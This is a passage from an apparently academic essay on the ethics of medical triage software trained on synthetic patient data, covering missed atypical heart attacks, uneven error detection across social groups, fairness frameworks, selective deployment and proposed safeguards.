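Testing on synthetic patients can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model catches 90 per cent of typical heart attacks and 40 per cent of atypical ones, and 20 in 100 real heart attacks are atypical. Its true sensitivity is 80 per cent. If the generator has reduced the atypical cases to 4 in 100, a test on its synthetic patients will give 88 per cent, because it includes too few of the atypical cases that the model often misses. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* (Vanin, Hagar and Glazier, 2026) favours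 wider use of synthetic data but still calls for rigorous tests on independent real data.

The real data in these studies are stored records, and none of the experiments in this section followed patients whose doctors used the resulting model. The Boston study of AMIE involved real patients but did not test the effect of training on synthetic data. The experiments show that an added bias can carry over into a model's predictions, but did not measure whether doctors would act on those predictions or whether anyone would be harmed.

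## Who finds out when treatment was wrong?

The harm a faulty model does depends partly on how often someone catches its mistakes. After the clinic sent the hypothetical cleaner home with antacids, five things would normally have to happen to correct the mistake. Each takes resources that she has less of than most patients.

| Step | What it takes | Where the cleaner could get stuck |
|---|---|---|
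| Suspecting an error | Medical knowledge, language | She doesn't know that a heart attack can feel like nausea and an aching jaw |
| Getting a second opinion | Time, money | She works nights and loses pay if she misses a shift |
| Being believed | Standing, language | Her file already contains a low risk score |
| Having the error recorded | Standing, knowledge of procedures | A member of staff has to decide to report it |
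| Obtaining redress | Time, money, language, knowledge of her rights | She has to make a written case in her second language |

Chance can make some of these steps unnecessary. A heart scan done years later for another reason might reveal the old damage even if she had never suspected anything. Researchers have studied all five steps in ordinary care. Their studies show who tends to uncover medical errors in general, but none concerned AI trained on synthetic data.

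### Suspecting an error and getting it checked

Patients' suspicion that their treatment was wrong is hard to study because those who suspect nothing have nothing to report. *Patient-reported harm from NHS treatment or care, or the lack of access* (Crocker, Cromwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a telephone survey of 10,064 people in Britain, in which 9.7 per cent said the National Health Service had harmed them in the previous three years. The figure was 16.7 per cent in the lowest social grade and 5.5 per cent in the highest, with no significant difference by ethnicity. Because people who were harmed without realising it would have answered no, the survey can't show whether ethnic groups suffer equal harm or notice different shares of it.

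Researchers can partly avoid this problem by looking for errors themselves. In a study of 1,666 parents of children in seven North American hospitals, they searched medical records and incident reports, questioned clinicians and interviewed families. Pairs of physicians then judged each suspected event without knowing which language the parents preferred. Care had harmed 26 of the 147 children whose parents were more comfortable in a language other than English (17.7 per cent), compared with 9.6 per cent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for illness, length of stay and other factors, the odds of harm were 2.1 times as high for the first group, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.7.

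Every hospital in that study had interpreters, but staff had not identified 24 of the 147 parents as preferring another language. In *Patient Safety Events Among People from Ethnic Minority Backgrounds*, Chauhan, Joseph and colleagues (2025) found something similar in 628 records from Australian cancer services. The records gave a preferred language other than English for 278 patients but listed only 177 as needing an interpreter. About a third of all the patients had at least one safety event, and events were associated with notes that no interpreter was required. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show that these patients were at greater risk than other Australians.

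The study of parents also suggests that what researchers find depends on who speaks up. Children whose parents had been to college had 1.8 times the odds of a harmful event, the opposite of what one would expect if disadvantage always meant more harm. Earlier research had found that educated parents report more safety problems. Leaving out events that only families had reported lowered the ratio to 1.6, so reporting explains at most part of the difference.

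A patient who suspects an error may need a lot of help to confirm it. *Experiences of people from minoritised groups who report healthcare-related harm* (Thana, Crocker and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 48 people in Britain. One woman's family doctor repeatedly dismissed the pain in her thumb as normal. Her father, who lived abroad, arranged for her to see a specialist there, and scans showed inflammatory damage to the bone. Back in Britain, a different doctor took the scans seriously and referred her to a surgeon. She had her operation three years after her first visit, by which time she had given up her job. Without a father who could arrange an appointment abroad, she might still have been told that her pain was normal. All the participants already believed that the health service had harmed them, so the interviews can't show how many people give up before reaching that conclusion.

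Formal requests for a second opinion require other skills. In *Epistemic conflict in neurodevelopmental assessment*, Adamou, Clayton and Kyriakidou (2026) analysed all 51 written requests that one English service received in 2025 from adults it had assessed for ADHD or autism but not diagnosed. All but one used clinical terms to challenge the decision. Some patients argued that they had seemed fine at the appointment only because they had made an exhausting effort to. This argument appeared in every request written by a professional advocate, but in only 43 per cent of those written by patients alone. Knowing to make this argument may give some patients an advantage.

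The requests also put patients in a bind that Adamou and colleagues call the competence paradox. A patient has to write a clear, organised letter to explain that she has trouble concentrating or organising things, and a reviewer may take the letter as evidence that she is fine. Patients who cannot write such a letter never appear in the sample. The team calls this exclusion procedural epistemic injustice, because the form of the challenge excludes people before anyone decides whether to believe them. One researcher did all the coding, and the service's data lacked ethnicity and income. The published results cover the letters but not the decisions that followed, so it is unclear how often a good letter counted against its writer. A clear letter would not cast doubt on the cleaner's heart attack, but she would still have to write one.

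### Being believed

Patients with medical knowledge may still be ignored. Another person Thana and colleagues interviewed had blood cancer and knew the safety protocol for a high dose of the drug methotrexate. The hospital team failed to follow it and dismissed the patient's warnings, and the patient suffered kidney damage as a result, some of it permanent.

In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (2025), Beach, Harrigian and colleagues used software to search 13 million notes from a US health system for phrases that cast doubt on a patient, such as "claims", "insists" or "poor historian" (someone who gives an unreliable account of their illness). Notes about Black patients had 1.29 times the odds of containing such a phrase, after adjustment for addiction, severe mental illness and other factors. Clinicians were also less likely to describe Black patients as good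 historians. These findings help to fill a gap in the argument about testimonial injustice because they concern what doctors write, which a synthetic data generator could learn.

The difference is small in absolute terms. Only 0.82 per cent of notes contained such language, so a ratio of 1.29 means roughly two extra notes per thousand. Beach and colleagues think this is only a small part of the problem because doctors can express doubt in subtler ways. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* partly supports them. It found milder words, such as "denies" and "complains", in most of 54,936 hospital admission notes, again more often for Black patients than for White ones. But doctors use these words out of habit, and they will have believed many of the patients they describe this way.

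The pattern does not hold for every minority. Beach and colleagues found less doubt in notes about Asian patients than in notes about White patients, and no overall difference for Hispanic patients. A word search also cannot show whether the doubt was justified. A confused patient may well be a poor historian, so Hummel would want to know how often doctors were wrong about each group.

### What reaches the safety records

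Hospitals rely heavily on staff to report errors voluntarily, and *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* describes under-reporting as endemic. If staff missed the same share of errors for every group of patients, the reports would still show fairly which patients suffer them. Schulson, Novack and colleagues (2021), in *Inpatient patient safety events in vulnerable populations*, tested this at one US academic hospital. They compared staff reports with an automated search of the electronic records for 141,877 hospital stays, and looked for differences by race, insurance and English proficiency.

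Schulson and colleagues found that staff reported fewer safety events for Asian and Latino patients than for White patients, but an automated search found no difference. For Black patients, the automated search found 11 per cent more events. Patients with limited English had 11 per cent fewer staff reports. The researchers conclude that voluntary reporting may miss safety events in vulnerable groups. *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, offers a possible reason. Interviewees worried that incidents affecting patients who did not speak English went unreported, and staff were often unsure how to classify a communication barrier on the form.

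The same hospital data suggest that vulnerable patients do not always suffer more errors. Taking both methods together, Schulson and colleagues found no general increase in risk. Patients with limited English had 9 per cent fewer events, whereas the study of parents found about twice the odds of harm. One study covered adults and the other children, but they also looked for harm differently. The researchers in the children's hospitals asked the families, while an automated search finds only what has left a trace in the record, such as a sudden return to hospital. If the cleaner went home and never came back, the search would find nothing, and as an outpatient she would not have been in the hospital's data anyway.

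*Observed Versus Expected Distribution of Patient Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity* (Quayson, Alston and Fabbri, 2023) offers more reassuring evidence from a safety-net hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured people. Staff filed 2,405 safety reports about obstetric and gynaecological patients, and a committee reviewed 411 of the cases. The racial mix of the reviewed cases did not differ significantly from that of the hospital's patients, although staff filed slightly fewer reports than expected about Asian patients.

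This is a counterexample to the claim that hospitals always overlook errors affecting minorities, but a weak one. The team warns that the study may have been too small to detect a difference. The study also compared the reviewed cases with the hospital's patients rather than with only those who came to harm. Nationally, Black women have two to three times White women's risk of severe complications around childbirth. Black patients made up 14.5 per cent of this hospital's patients, so if they had twice everyone else's risk, they would have made up about 25 per cent of the severe cases. They made up 19 per cent of the 132 severe cases the committee reviewed, a shortfall that could be due to chance.

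*Race Differences in Reported Harmful Patient Safety Events* (2020), a study of ten hospitals around Washington, DC, found that White patients were over-represented in 5,038 staff reports of harm. It did not establish whether White patients suffered more harm or staff were more likely to report harm to them.

### Complaints, claims and lawsuits

Few patients take formal action even when they know something went wrong. Of those who told Crocker and colleagues that the health service had harmed them, 67 per cent talked to friends or family, 17 per cent made a formal complaint and 2.1 per cent claimed compensation. People with a degree had nearly twice the odds of taking formal action as people who left school with basic qualifications. Most of those who complained thought the service handled their complaint badly.

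New Zealand is a useful place to test why patients stay silent, because injured patients there can claim compensation without a lawyer and most do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. *Claiming behaviour in a no-fault system of medical injury* (Bismark, Brennan and colleagues, 2006) matched compensation claims to a review of 6,579 hospital records from 1998. *Relationship between complaints and quality of care in New Zealand* (2006) used the same review to study complaints to the health ombudsman. The table compares their results with those of *Negligent care and malpractice claiming behavior in Utah and Colorado* (2000), which examined 14,700 records from 1992. An odds ratio below 1 means that the group was less likely to claim or complain.

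| Action | Injured patients who took it | Odds ratio, poorer patients | Odds ratio, older patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint, New Zealand | 0.4% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Compensation claim, New Zealand | 2.9% of those eligible | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Lawsuit, Utah and Colorado | 3% of those injured by negligence | 0.28 | 0.14 |

In New Zealand, "poorer" means living in the most deprived areas, and in the United States it means being on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Māori and Pacific patients were also less likely to claim, with odds ratios of 0.47 and 0.26. The result for Māori patients was no longer statistically significant when the team considered only injuries that qualified for compensation.

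Claims were about as rare in New Zealand as in the two American states, so the cost of lawyers can't be the whole explanation. Bismark and colleagues suggest that many patients never realise that their care injured them, because it is hard to tell an injury from the illness itself. Others may know but decide not to claim. Compensation is modest, and retired people cannot claim for lost earnings. In Britain, people most often told Crocker and colleagues that they had not taken legal action because they did not want to claim money from the health service.

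More severe injuries are also more likely to lead to complaints. In New Zealand, the odds of a complaint were 11 times higher after a serious permanent injury than after a temporary one, and 18 times higher after a death. Even so, only 2 of the 48 serious and preventable injuries led to a complaint. If the cleaner died at home, her family might be more likely to complain than she would have been, provided they connected her death with her clinic visit.

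*Learning from complaints in healthcare* (van Dael, Reader and colleagues, 2020), a review of research from many countries, found that people from ethnic minorities and people with low incomes or little education are under-represented among those who complain. The barriers included being too ill, feeling powerless and being unable to read. *Understanding the factors that shape patient choices in bringing a claim* (Assame, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) reported that fewer people on low incomes brought negligence claims in England after most such claims lost legal aid, but found no research on whether ethnicity affects who brings a claim.

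Not every disadvantage makes people less likely to sue or complain. *Do the poor sue more?* (1993), a study of lawsuits in New York, found that poor patients' odds of suing were about a fifth of other patients', but that race made no independent difference. That result rests on only 51 people who sued. In Britain, people who could not work because of illness or disability were about twice as likely as employed people to contact the health service's patient advice service, probably because they deal with the health service often enough to know how it works. The evidence that people miss out on redress is therefore stronger for poverty and old age than for race.

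### What a synthetic-data fault adds

Patients can see some errors. One patient whom Thana and colleagues interviewed could see on the X-ray the broken bone that the doctor dismissed. But nobody at the bedside can see that a generator dropped heart attacks without chest pain from its synthetic data. The doctor sees only a low risk score and may not know that the software learned from synthetic data, and the patient may not know that there was a score.

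A falsely reassuring score, like the falsely reassuring X-ray reports that He and colleagues studied, also makes the patient less likely to suspect an error and the next doctor less likely to believe her. A second opinion may not catch the error if it relies on the same software. After smoothing, the triage software missed 34 of every 100 heart attacks in group B, the hypothetical group with more atypical cases. If two clinics each missed 34 per cent independently, both would miss about 12 of the 100. If they used the same software and entered the same symptoms, both could miss all 34.

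Much of this applies to any opaque medical software, but synthetic data adds another hidden stage where cases can disappear. Faulty software, unlike a careless doctor, repeats the same mistake, so a hospital that follows up enough patients could find the pattern even if none of them complained.

### Uneven detection and the next set of records

Uneven detection can widen the gap that smoothing creates. Suppose that, in the two-group example, someone later catches 40 per cent of the misses in group A but only 20 per cent in group B. These rates are invented, but they don't require a large difference at any one step. A patient with an 80 per cent chance of getting through each of the four steps up to having the error recorded has a 41 per cent chance of getting through all four. If the chance at each step is 67 per cent, the overall chance falls to 20 per cent.

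| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed per 100 heart attacks | 13 | 34 |
| Misses later caught (invented) | 40% | 20% |
| Never caught per 100 heart attacks | 7.8 | 27.2 |
| True sensitivity of the software | 87% | 66% |
| Sensitivity according to the corrected records | 94% | 91% |

Before anyone catches an error, group B has 2.6 times as many missed heart attacks per 100 as group A. After some are caught, it has 3.5 times as many that remain uncaught. The difference between the groups shrinks slightly, from 21 to 19.4 per 100, because catching errors helps both. But if group B had the same catch rate as group A, another 6.8 of its patients per 100 would learn that their heart attack had been missed.

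Missed diagnoses that nobody catches later can also distort a fairness check, as in the earlier example of the women whose heart attacks doctors recorded as reflux. The hospital's records contain only the heart attacks that the software flagged or someone caught later. In those records, the gap between the groups is about 4 points, but the true gap is 21.

An uncaught error then enters the records as if it were a correct diagnosis. The cleaner's file lists reflux, and the next developer has no reason to doubt it. In group B, 40 of every 100 heart attacks are atypical. If people catch missed atypical and typical cases equally often, the records will show 72.8 of those 100 heart attacks, of which 17.6, or 24 per cent, will be atypical. Without smoothing, the figure would have been 33 per cent, so the synthetic data has made the next set of real records less accurate. A new generator trained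 on those records would start from 24 per cent and might lower the share further by smoothing.

This loop is an inference, since no study appears to have followed a missed diagnosis from a clinic into a later model's training data. Equal detection would help but would not fully correct the records. If people caught 40 per cent of group B's misses as well, 20 of the 34 missed patients would still have the wrong diagnosis in their files, and the records would still show only 29 per cent of the group's heart attacks as atypical.

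## What do non-maleficence and justice require when most patients gain?

In the two-group example, smoothing made the software worse for everyone. Deciding whether to use synthetic data is harder when it improves a model for most people. Suppose a hospital's current software catches 90 per cent of typical heart attacks and 60 per cent of atypical ones. A new version, trained largely on synthetic data, catches 95 per cent of typical heart attacks but only 30 per cent of atypical ones, with no change in false alarms. As before, group A has 900 of the region's 1,000 heart attacks, 5 per cent of them atypical, and group B has 100, 40 per cent of them atypical.

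| Change with the new software | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical heart attacks caught | +42.8 | +3 | +45.8 |
| Atypical heart attacks caught | −13.5 | −12 | −25.5 |
| All heart attacks caught | +29.3 | −9 | +20.3 |
| Sensitivity | 88.5% to 91.8% | 78% to 69% | 87.5% to 89.5% |

The numbers in this example are invented, and real hospitals seldom have comparable figures. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a scoping review, found that equity was rarely a primary concern in the studies it covered. It treats missing results for a group as a sign of uncertainty, not of confirmed harm. The hospital in the example knows exactly who gains and who loses, but it still has to decide what to do.

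### How much group B should count

In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes several ways of judging such a choice. Utilitarians add up the benefits, so they would install the new software and catch 20 more heart attacks. Others give priority to people who are worse off, even when they are harder to help. If each heart attack caught in group B counts as much as w caught in group A, the hospital should refuse the new software when 9w is greater than 29.25, that is, when w is greater than 3.25.

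Whether 3.25 is a lot is a matter of judgement. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's case of a family with one healthy child and one with a painful disability. If they move to the city, where the disabled child can get special treatment, the healthy child's level of well-being will be 20 and the disabled child's 10. If they move to the suburbs, the levels will be 25 and 9. Anyone who chooses the city values a gain of one unit for the disabled child above a gain of five for the healthy one. With a weight that high, the hospital would keep its present software. But the disabled child is much worse off than the healthy one, and someone who thinks the difference between groups A and B is smaller could consistently choose the city for the family and the new software for the hospital.

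The answer also depends on who counts as worse off. The present software already serves patients with atypical heart attacks worst, and 45 of them are in group A. If everyone with an atypical heart attack gets the extra weight, whatever their group, a weight of only 1.8 (45.75 divided by 25.5) is enough to reject the new software. That would protect the retired judge with a painless heart attack as much as the night cleaner, although the cleaner is probably worse off in most other ways.

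A stricter rule is to judge a change only by its effect on the worst off. John Rawls's difference principle, which he meant for the basic institutions of society and not for individual medical tools, permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Applied to the software, it would rule out the new version because group B's sensitivity falls from 78 to 69 per cent. It would also rule out a version that gained 100 detections in group A and lost one in group B, which is a good reason not to apply it so mechanically in a clinic.

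### Whether the new software harms anyone

Non-maleficence gives a different reason to refuse, but whether the new software harms group B depends on what it replaces. The first and last comparisons below use additional invented figures.

| Compared with | Caught per 100 heart attacks in group B | Effect of the new software, which catches 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without software | 65 | 4 more caught |
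| Present software, trained on sparse real data | 78 | 9 more missed |
| Software trained on many more real patients from group B | 85 | 16 more missed |

A hospital that replaced its present software with the new software would take away protection that group B already has, which is a harm in the ordinary sense. A clinic with no software could truthfully say that group B gains from the new software, but only on average. If the clinic's doctors catch 45 of the group's 60 typical heart attacks and 20 of its 40 atypical ones, the new software catches 57 and 12. Twelve more people with typical heart attacks would be diagnosed, but that would not help the eight more people with atypical ones who would go home undiagnosed.

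The new software looks worst when compared with software trained on better data, but failing to provide something better is usually a failure to help, which beneficence and justice cover more naturally than non-maleficence. It comes closer to harm if the developer had planned to recruit patients from group B and dropped the plan because synthetic data was cheaper.

Imposing a risk is different from causing an injury, though non-maleficence rules out unreasonable risks too. The new software raises the chance that a heart attack is missed from 22 to 31 per cent in group B, and lowers it from 11.5 to about 8 per cent in group A. People in group A therefore have good reason to agree to the change in advance, but people in group B do not.

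It is much harder to show that the change injured a particular person. The new software misses 28 of group B's 40 atypical heart attacks, and the present software would have missed 16 of those 28 anyway, assuming that the new version finds none that the present one misses. If the new software missed a woman's atypical heart attack, there is therefore a 12 in 28 (43 per cent) chance that the present software would have caught it. She could learn everything about the error and still be unable to show that the change probably injured her, even though the increase in risk is plain from the hospital's own figures.

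Whether that risk is unreasonable depends partly on the alternatives. The hospital could run both versions and test every patient flagged by either. It would then catch at least 95 per cent of typical heart attacks and at least 60 per cent of atypical ones, keeping all the gains without the losses, but with more false alarms. If the hospital can afford the extra blood tests, using the new software alone would be hard to defend.

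### Whether disbelief is a harm of its own

Della Croce (2023) argues in *Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence* that testimonial injustice itself breaches non-maleficence. On this view, doctors absorb the same stereotypes as everyone else, and a doctor who never examines them commits what Beauchamp and Childress call inadvertent negligence. The resulting disbelief harms the person both as a knower and as a patient.

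Della Croce matches three of Fricker's harms with norms from Beauchamp and Childress to show harm to the patient as a knower. Treating someone as an unreliable source attacks her capacity to reason, which breaks the rule against causing suffering. It insults her social group, which breaks the rule against causing offence. It can also destroy her confidence in her own judgement, which deprives her of one of the goods of life. Della Croce then uses ordinary care for fibromyalgia to show harm to the patient as a patient. Research has linked disbelief of these patients to too much or too little medication, abandoned treatment, and stress that worsens the condition.

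Two variations on the cleaner's case show that Della Croce has identified a harm that a count of missed heart attacks leaves out. In one, the doctor thinks the cleaner is exaggerating, but a nurse orders a blood test anyway and finds the heart attack. The cleaner gets the right treatment, yet the doctor has still insulted her, and she may hesitate to come back next time. In the other, the doctor believes every word but trusts the software and sends her home, so she suffers the clinical harm without being disbelieved.

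When prejudice does lead to a missed heart attack, however, the missed heart attack is the practical harm of the disbelief. Counting it as both a missed diagnosis and an injustice could change the decision. Suppose a hospital committee gives group B double weight. The group's nine lost detections count as 18, less than group A's gain of 29, so the committee approves the new software. If the committee also counts the same nine people as victims of injustice, the total becomes 36 and it rejects the software. Only the insult and the loss of confidence should be counted separately, and only for patients whom someone actually disbelieved.

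A patient who never notices the disbelief is a harder case. Dunne and Kotsonis argue in *Carving at the Joints* that epistemic wrongs do not always produce epistemic harms. If the cleaner never learns that the doctor doubted her, and her confidence is intact, she has not suffered from the doubt or taken offence at it. Della Croce can still appeal to Beauchamp and Childress's definition of harm, taken from Joel Feinberg, as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. People can suffer such a setback without knowing it, for example when someone secretly ruins their reputation. The argument then depends on the claim that patients have an interest in being taken seriously, even if they never learn that they were doubted. That claim is plausible, but it needs its own defence.

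The argument also covers only part of the problem with synthetic data, because a developer whose generator omits jaw pain has not disbelieved anyone. That developer can be blamed simply for being careless about risk. Della Croce concedes that non-maleficence only requires doctors to refrain from injustice, while much of the prejudice comes from the wider society.

Wallaert and Segers (2023), in *Putting "Epistemic Injustice" to Work in Bioethics*, reply that hermeneutical and contributory injustice create positive duties too. On their view, respect for autonomy requires doctors to learn from how patients describe their illness, and institutions to make this possible. They admit that the established principles may already cover everything the concept of epistemic injustice does, but think the concept can make those broad principles more specific. For the triage clinic, due care could then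 include asking the cleaner what she feels and letting her answer count against the score. The link to non-maleficence makes disbelief harder to justify, though, as Hummel notes, it does not settle which considerations outweigh others.

### Withholding software that helps most people

If the hospital refuses the new software for group B's sake, 29 people in group A will have heart attacks that the software could have caught. Some writers would call this levelling down, or achieving equality by making the better off worse off. Parfit's objection is that people who think inequality is bad in itself have to say that blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one way, even though it would help no blind person. Most egalitarians also care about how well people's lives go, so they would never recommend it. Parfit (2012) answers that this misses the point, because it is implausible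 that levelling down is good in any respect. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. The hospital doesn't need to settle this dispute, because neither side recommends blinding people to make them equal.

Some software developers do level down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) finds that many methods achieve fairness by making every group worse off, or by bringing the best-served groups down to the level of the worst, and that researchers in the field do not take the measurements needed to justify this. If the hospital equalised the new software's sensitivity by cutting it to 69 per cent for group A, the software would miss about 205 more heart attacks and help nobody in group B.

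Keeping the present software for everyone is different, because group B keeps nine detections that it would otherwise lose. The levelling-down objection applies only if the hospital could give the new software to group A alone but refuses.

*The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) defends using a tool only for the groups it works well for. Its clearest example is a breast cancer tool that Cambridge researchers built from the records of almost a million women. The researchers left men out because only one man has breast cancer for every 100 women who do, and the disease differs between the sexes. This made no man worse off, and waiting for enough data on men would have kept a useful tool from women.

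Melanoma is a harder case because patients with dark skin have also suffered historic injustice. A Google algorithm later used in the DermAssist app was trained to recognize 26 skin conditions from 16,530 samples, of which 46 showed the darkest skin type. Google said it gathered more data before launch, but no published results show whether the app helps or harms dark-skinned patients in practice. If it harmed them and helped light-skinned patients, Vandersluis and Savulescu would offer it only to light-skinned patients for the time being. They follow Parfit in giving the worse off priority, but not absolute priority. In return, they want developers to explain the exclusion openly and collect the missing data urgently, and they want excluded patients to have easier access to human specialists. If the app gave dark-skinned patients more false alarms but still benefited them overall, Vandersluis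 and Savulescu would offer it to everyone, with accuracy figures for each group.

In the heart attack example, using the new software for group A and the present software for group B would catch 29 more heart attacks than now, compared with 20 more if the hospital used the new software for everyone. Group B would be no worse off, but the gap in sensitivity between the groups would still grow from 10.5 to about 14 points. In group A, the new software would also miss 13.5 more atypical heart attacks than the present one. The hospital would do better to divide patients by symptom and use the present software for anyone without chest pain, which would catch about 46 more heart attacks than now and leave no one worse off.

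Sorting patients this way has its own risks. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* warns that deciding which cases are simple enough for automation is itself a high-stakes clinical judgement. That judgement is easier here than in many diseases, because a nurse can ask about chest pain before anyone knows the diagnosis. But a patient who calls her chest pain "wind" could still be assigned to the wrong software.

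Synthetic data makes selective deployment harder in a way that Vandersluis and Savulescu do not discuss. Their rule depends on knowing which groups the training data represents badly, but a developer who has balanced the dataset with synthetic patients may believe it represents everyone well. Software that detects unfamiliar patients might not help, because it compares each patient with the training data. If that data contains thousands of artificial women with nausea and a diagnosis of reflux, the cleaner will look familiar. Vandersluis and Savulescu say that developers should wait when nobody can reliably identify the patients a system fails. By that reasoning, a hospital should not deploy a model trained on synthetic data until someone has found out, using real patients, whom it fails.

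They also limit their conclusions to rare conditions and say that common ones such as heart disease need separate study. The excuse that the data cannot be collected is certainly weaker for heart attacks than for male breast cancer.

### Objections to selective deployment

Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*, question the benefit that selective deployment is supposed to preserve. They argue that a good result for one group during development is at best a premature claim, because the model must still be shown to work in real clinics. Waiting denies group A 29 detections only if the new software works as well in clinics as it did in testing. This objection is stronger if the developer tested the software on synthetic patients.

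How developers divide patients also matters. Goetz, Seedat, Vandersluis and colleagues (2024) warn in *Generalization* that selecting patients by social category rather than biology could propagate injustice. Selecting by sex is reasonable for a breast cancer tool because hormones affect the disease. Refusing a heart attack tool to people who speak English as a second language would be much harder to justify, because their hearts are no different.

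Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025), in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, warns that small excluded groups, such as people with rare diseases, may always depend on human doctors, whose skills may decline once software handles most other patients. Group B would then be worse off in the long run. Vandersluis and Savulescu worry that a company that can sell a version for the majority has less reason to finish one for everybody else, so they want regulators to check its plans and deadlines.

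Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025), in *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, prefer to adjust the threshold at which a test counts as positive. Their main example is bowel cancer screening in ordinary care, without AI. The test measures blood in the stool, and women with cancer are more likely than men with cancer to fall below the threshold. England uses 120 micrograms per gram for both sexes, while Sweden uses 40 for women and 80 for men. As a result, Sweden detects more equal proportions of women's and men's cancers, but more of its patients have a colonoscopy that finds nothing.

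This suits heart attacks fairly well, because the follow-up blood test is safer than a colonoscopy. But it works only if the software still gives atypical heart attacks higher scores than reflux. If smoothing has erased that difference, the hospital would have to flag 60 per cent of all patients with nausea and jaw pain to catch 60 per cent of the heart attacks among them, which is no better than picking patients at random.

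### When better-off patients gain most

Baggio fears that synthetic data could create intervention-generated inequality, a term from earlier research for the inequality that arises when healthcare interventions disproportionately benefit less disadvantaged people. She expects this to happen partly because patients who cannot question an opaque system may distrust it and delay seeking care, ignore its advice or leave the health system altogether. She gives no measured case of this involving synthetic data.

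Inequality between groups can grow in two ways that call for different responses. If software catches ten more heart attacks per 100 in group A and two more in group B, inequality grows but both groups gain. Someone who gives priority to the worse off would welcome the software and then try to do more for group B. If group A gains and group B loses, as in the main example, the hospital also has to answer the charge that it harmed group B.

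Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a finger, show how long an unequal benefit can last. Nakagomi (2026), in *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, reports that they overestimate oxygen levels in Black patients, who are nearly three times as likely as White patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device misses. The problem went uncorrected for well over a decade after researchers documented it. Oximeters use no synthetic data and have helped patients of every race, but doctors relied on them every day without seeing the error. Nakagomi argues that AI can let such disadvantages accumulate, because better-placed groups get systems that suit them and can more easily contest mistakes, but accepts that well-governed AI could narrow the gaps.

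### Harm that the patient cannot detect

If group B's patients are less able to discover a missed heart attack, this matters to a utilitarian only through its effects. Suppose, as before, that someone later catches 40 per cent of the misses in group A and 20 per cent in group B. With the new software, group A then has about 17.6 fewer heart attacks that nobody ever finds, and group B has 7.2 more. The total still favours the software, but the weight on group B's losses needed to reverse that verdict drops from 3.25 to 2.4 times the weight on group A's gains. An error that nobody notices will also happen to the next patient, although a utilitarian might see some comfort in a patient's ignorance, since it spares her anger and fear.

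The priority view can also treat a patient as worse off because she can neither discover an error nor get it corrected, and so give more weight to protecting her from errors.

Whether patients can detect a harm matters most to people who think justice concerns how we treat one another as well as how well off everyone ends up. They may accept that drivers put pedestrians at risk, because pedestrians benefit from roads, and a pedestrian who is hit knows it and can sue. But people in group B get a worse test than before without being asked, and they may never know that they have a claim. On this view, the hospital wrongs them by imposing the risk, even in a year when none of them has a heart attack.

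Non-maleficence supports the same conclusion because it includes a duty of due care. The cleaner cannot compare her result with those of a thousand other patients, but the hospital can. If it never does, and treats the absence of complaints from group B as evidence that the software is safe for them, it is negligent even if the software later turns out to be safe.

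## Which safeguards protect patients who cannot detect the error?

The hypothetical cleaner thinks she has reflux, so she will not complain, ask for a second opinion or sue. Only safeguards that work without her noticing the error can protect her. This rules out complaints procedures and lawsuits, which begin when someone suspects a mistake. Checks on the data, the software and the outcomes of real patients can protect her because a developer, hospital or regulator is responsible for finding errors.

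### Thresholds and labels

Koul and colleagues suggest three limits for deciding whether to trust a model trained on synthetic data. The data should diverge from real data by at most 10 per cent, sensitivity should fall by at most 5 per cent in under-represented groups, and the risk of re-identifying a real patient should be at most 1 per cent. They offer these numbers as examples and do not report testing them. A developer could check all three limits before the software is used on patients.

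The first limit would not have protected the cleaner. Her hospital's generator cut heart attacks without chest pain from 3 per cent of records to 1 per cent. If divergence is measured as the share of records that would have to change for the real and synthetic datasets to match, it is 2 per cent here, and the data passes easily. It would still pass if the generator had dropped all of these heart attacks, with a divergence of 3 per cent. Applying the limit to each group separately works better. If 40 per cent of group B's heart attacks are atypical in the real records and 13 per cent in the synthetic ones, the divergence within group B is 27 per cent.

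The limit on lost sensitivity is closer to what matters. In the first two-group example, smoothing cut group B's sensitivity by 12 points, which is far too much to pass. Group A lost only 1.5 points and would pass, so the limit would not protect the retired judge with a painless heart attack. Applying the limit also requires many real patients. Estimating a sensitivity of 78 per cent to within five points requires about 260 confirmed heart attacks in group B alone, which may be more than one hospital has.

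The privacy limit protects the people whose records trained the generator, but blurring unusual records to meet that limit may make the sensitivity limit harder to meet.

Koul and colleagues also want every synthetic dataset to come with a description of the method that produced it, the ratio of synthetic to real records, and known gaps, such as the absence of patients with the most advanced kidney disease. They would require developers to disclose the generator's algorithm, settings and source code. This information would help the next developer, who could otherwise mistake synthetic records for real ones, and would let a hospital ask better questions before buying. But the description can't list gaps that nobody knows about, and it does little for the cleaner unless someone with the power to reject the software reads it.

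Some proposed safeguards would operate while the software is in use. One would flag any prediction that relies more than 50 per cent on synthetic features. It is hard to see how software would calculate this reliably, because training blends real and synthetic examples into the same parameters. Another would flag patients from groups with few real records, which is much easier because it only requires counting. If the triage screen showed that the training data included nine real women like the cleaner, the doctor might order a blood test whatever her score. But the developer would have to choose the right group to count, and doctors who see too many warnings tend to ignore them.

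They also propose an alarm that sounds when accuracy on real patients falls below accuracy on synthetic ones. The alarm is only as reliable as the hospital's diagnoses. In the earlier example of uneven detection, the software's true sensitivity for group B was 66 per cent, but it appeared to be 91 per cent when calculated from the hospital's records. If sensitivity on synthetic patients had been 90 per cent, the alarm would not have sounded.

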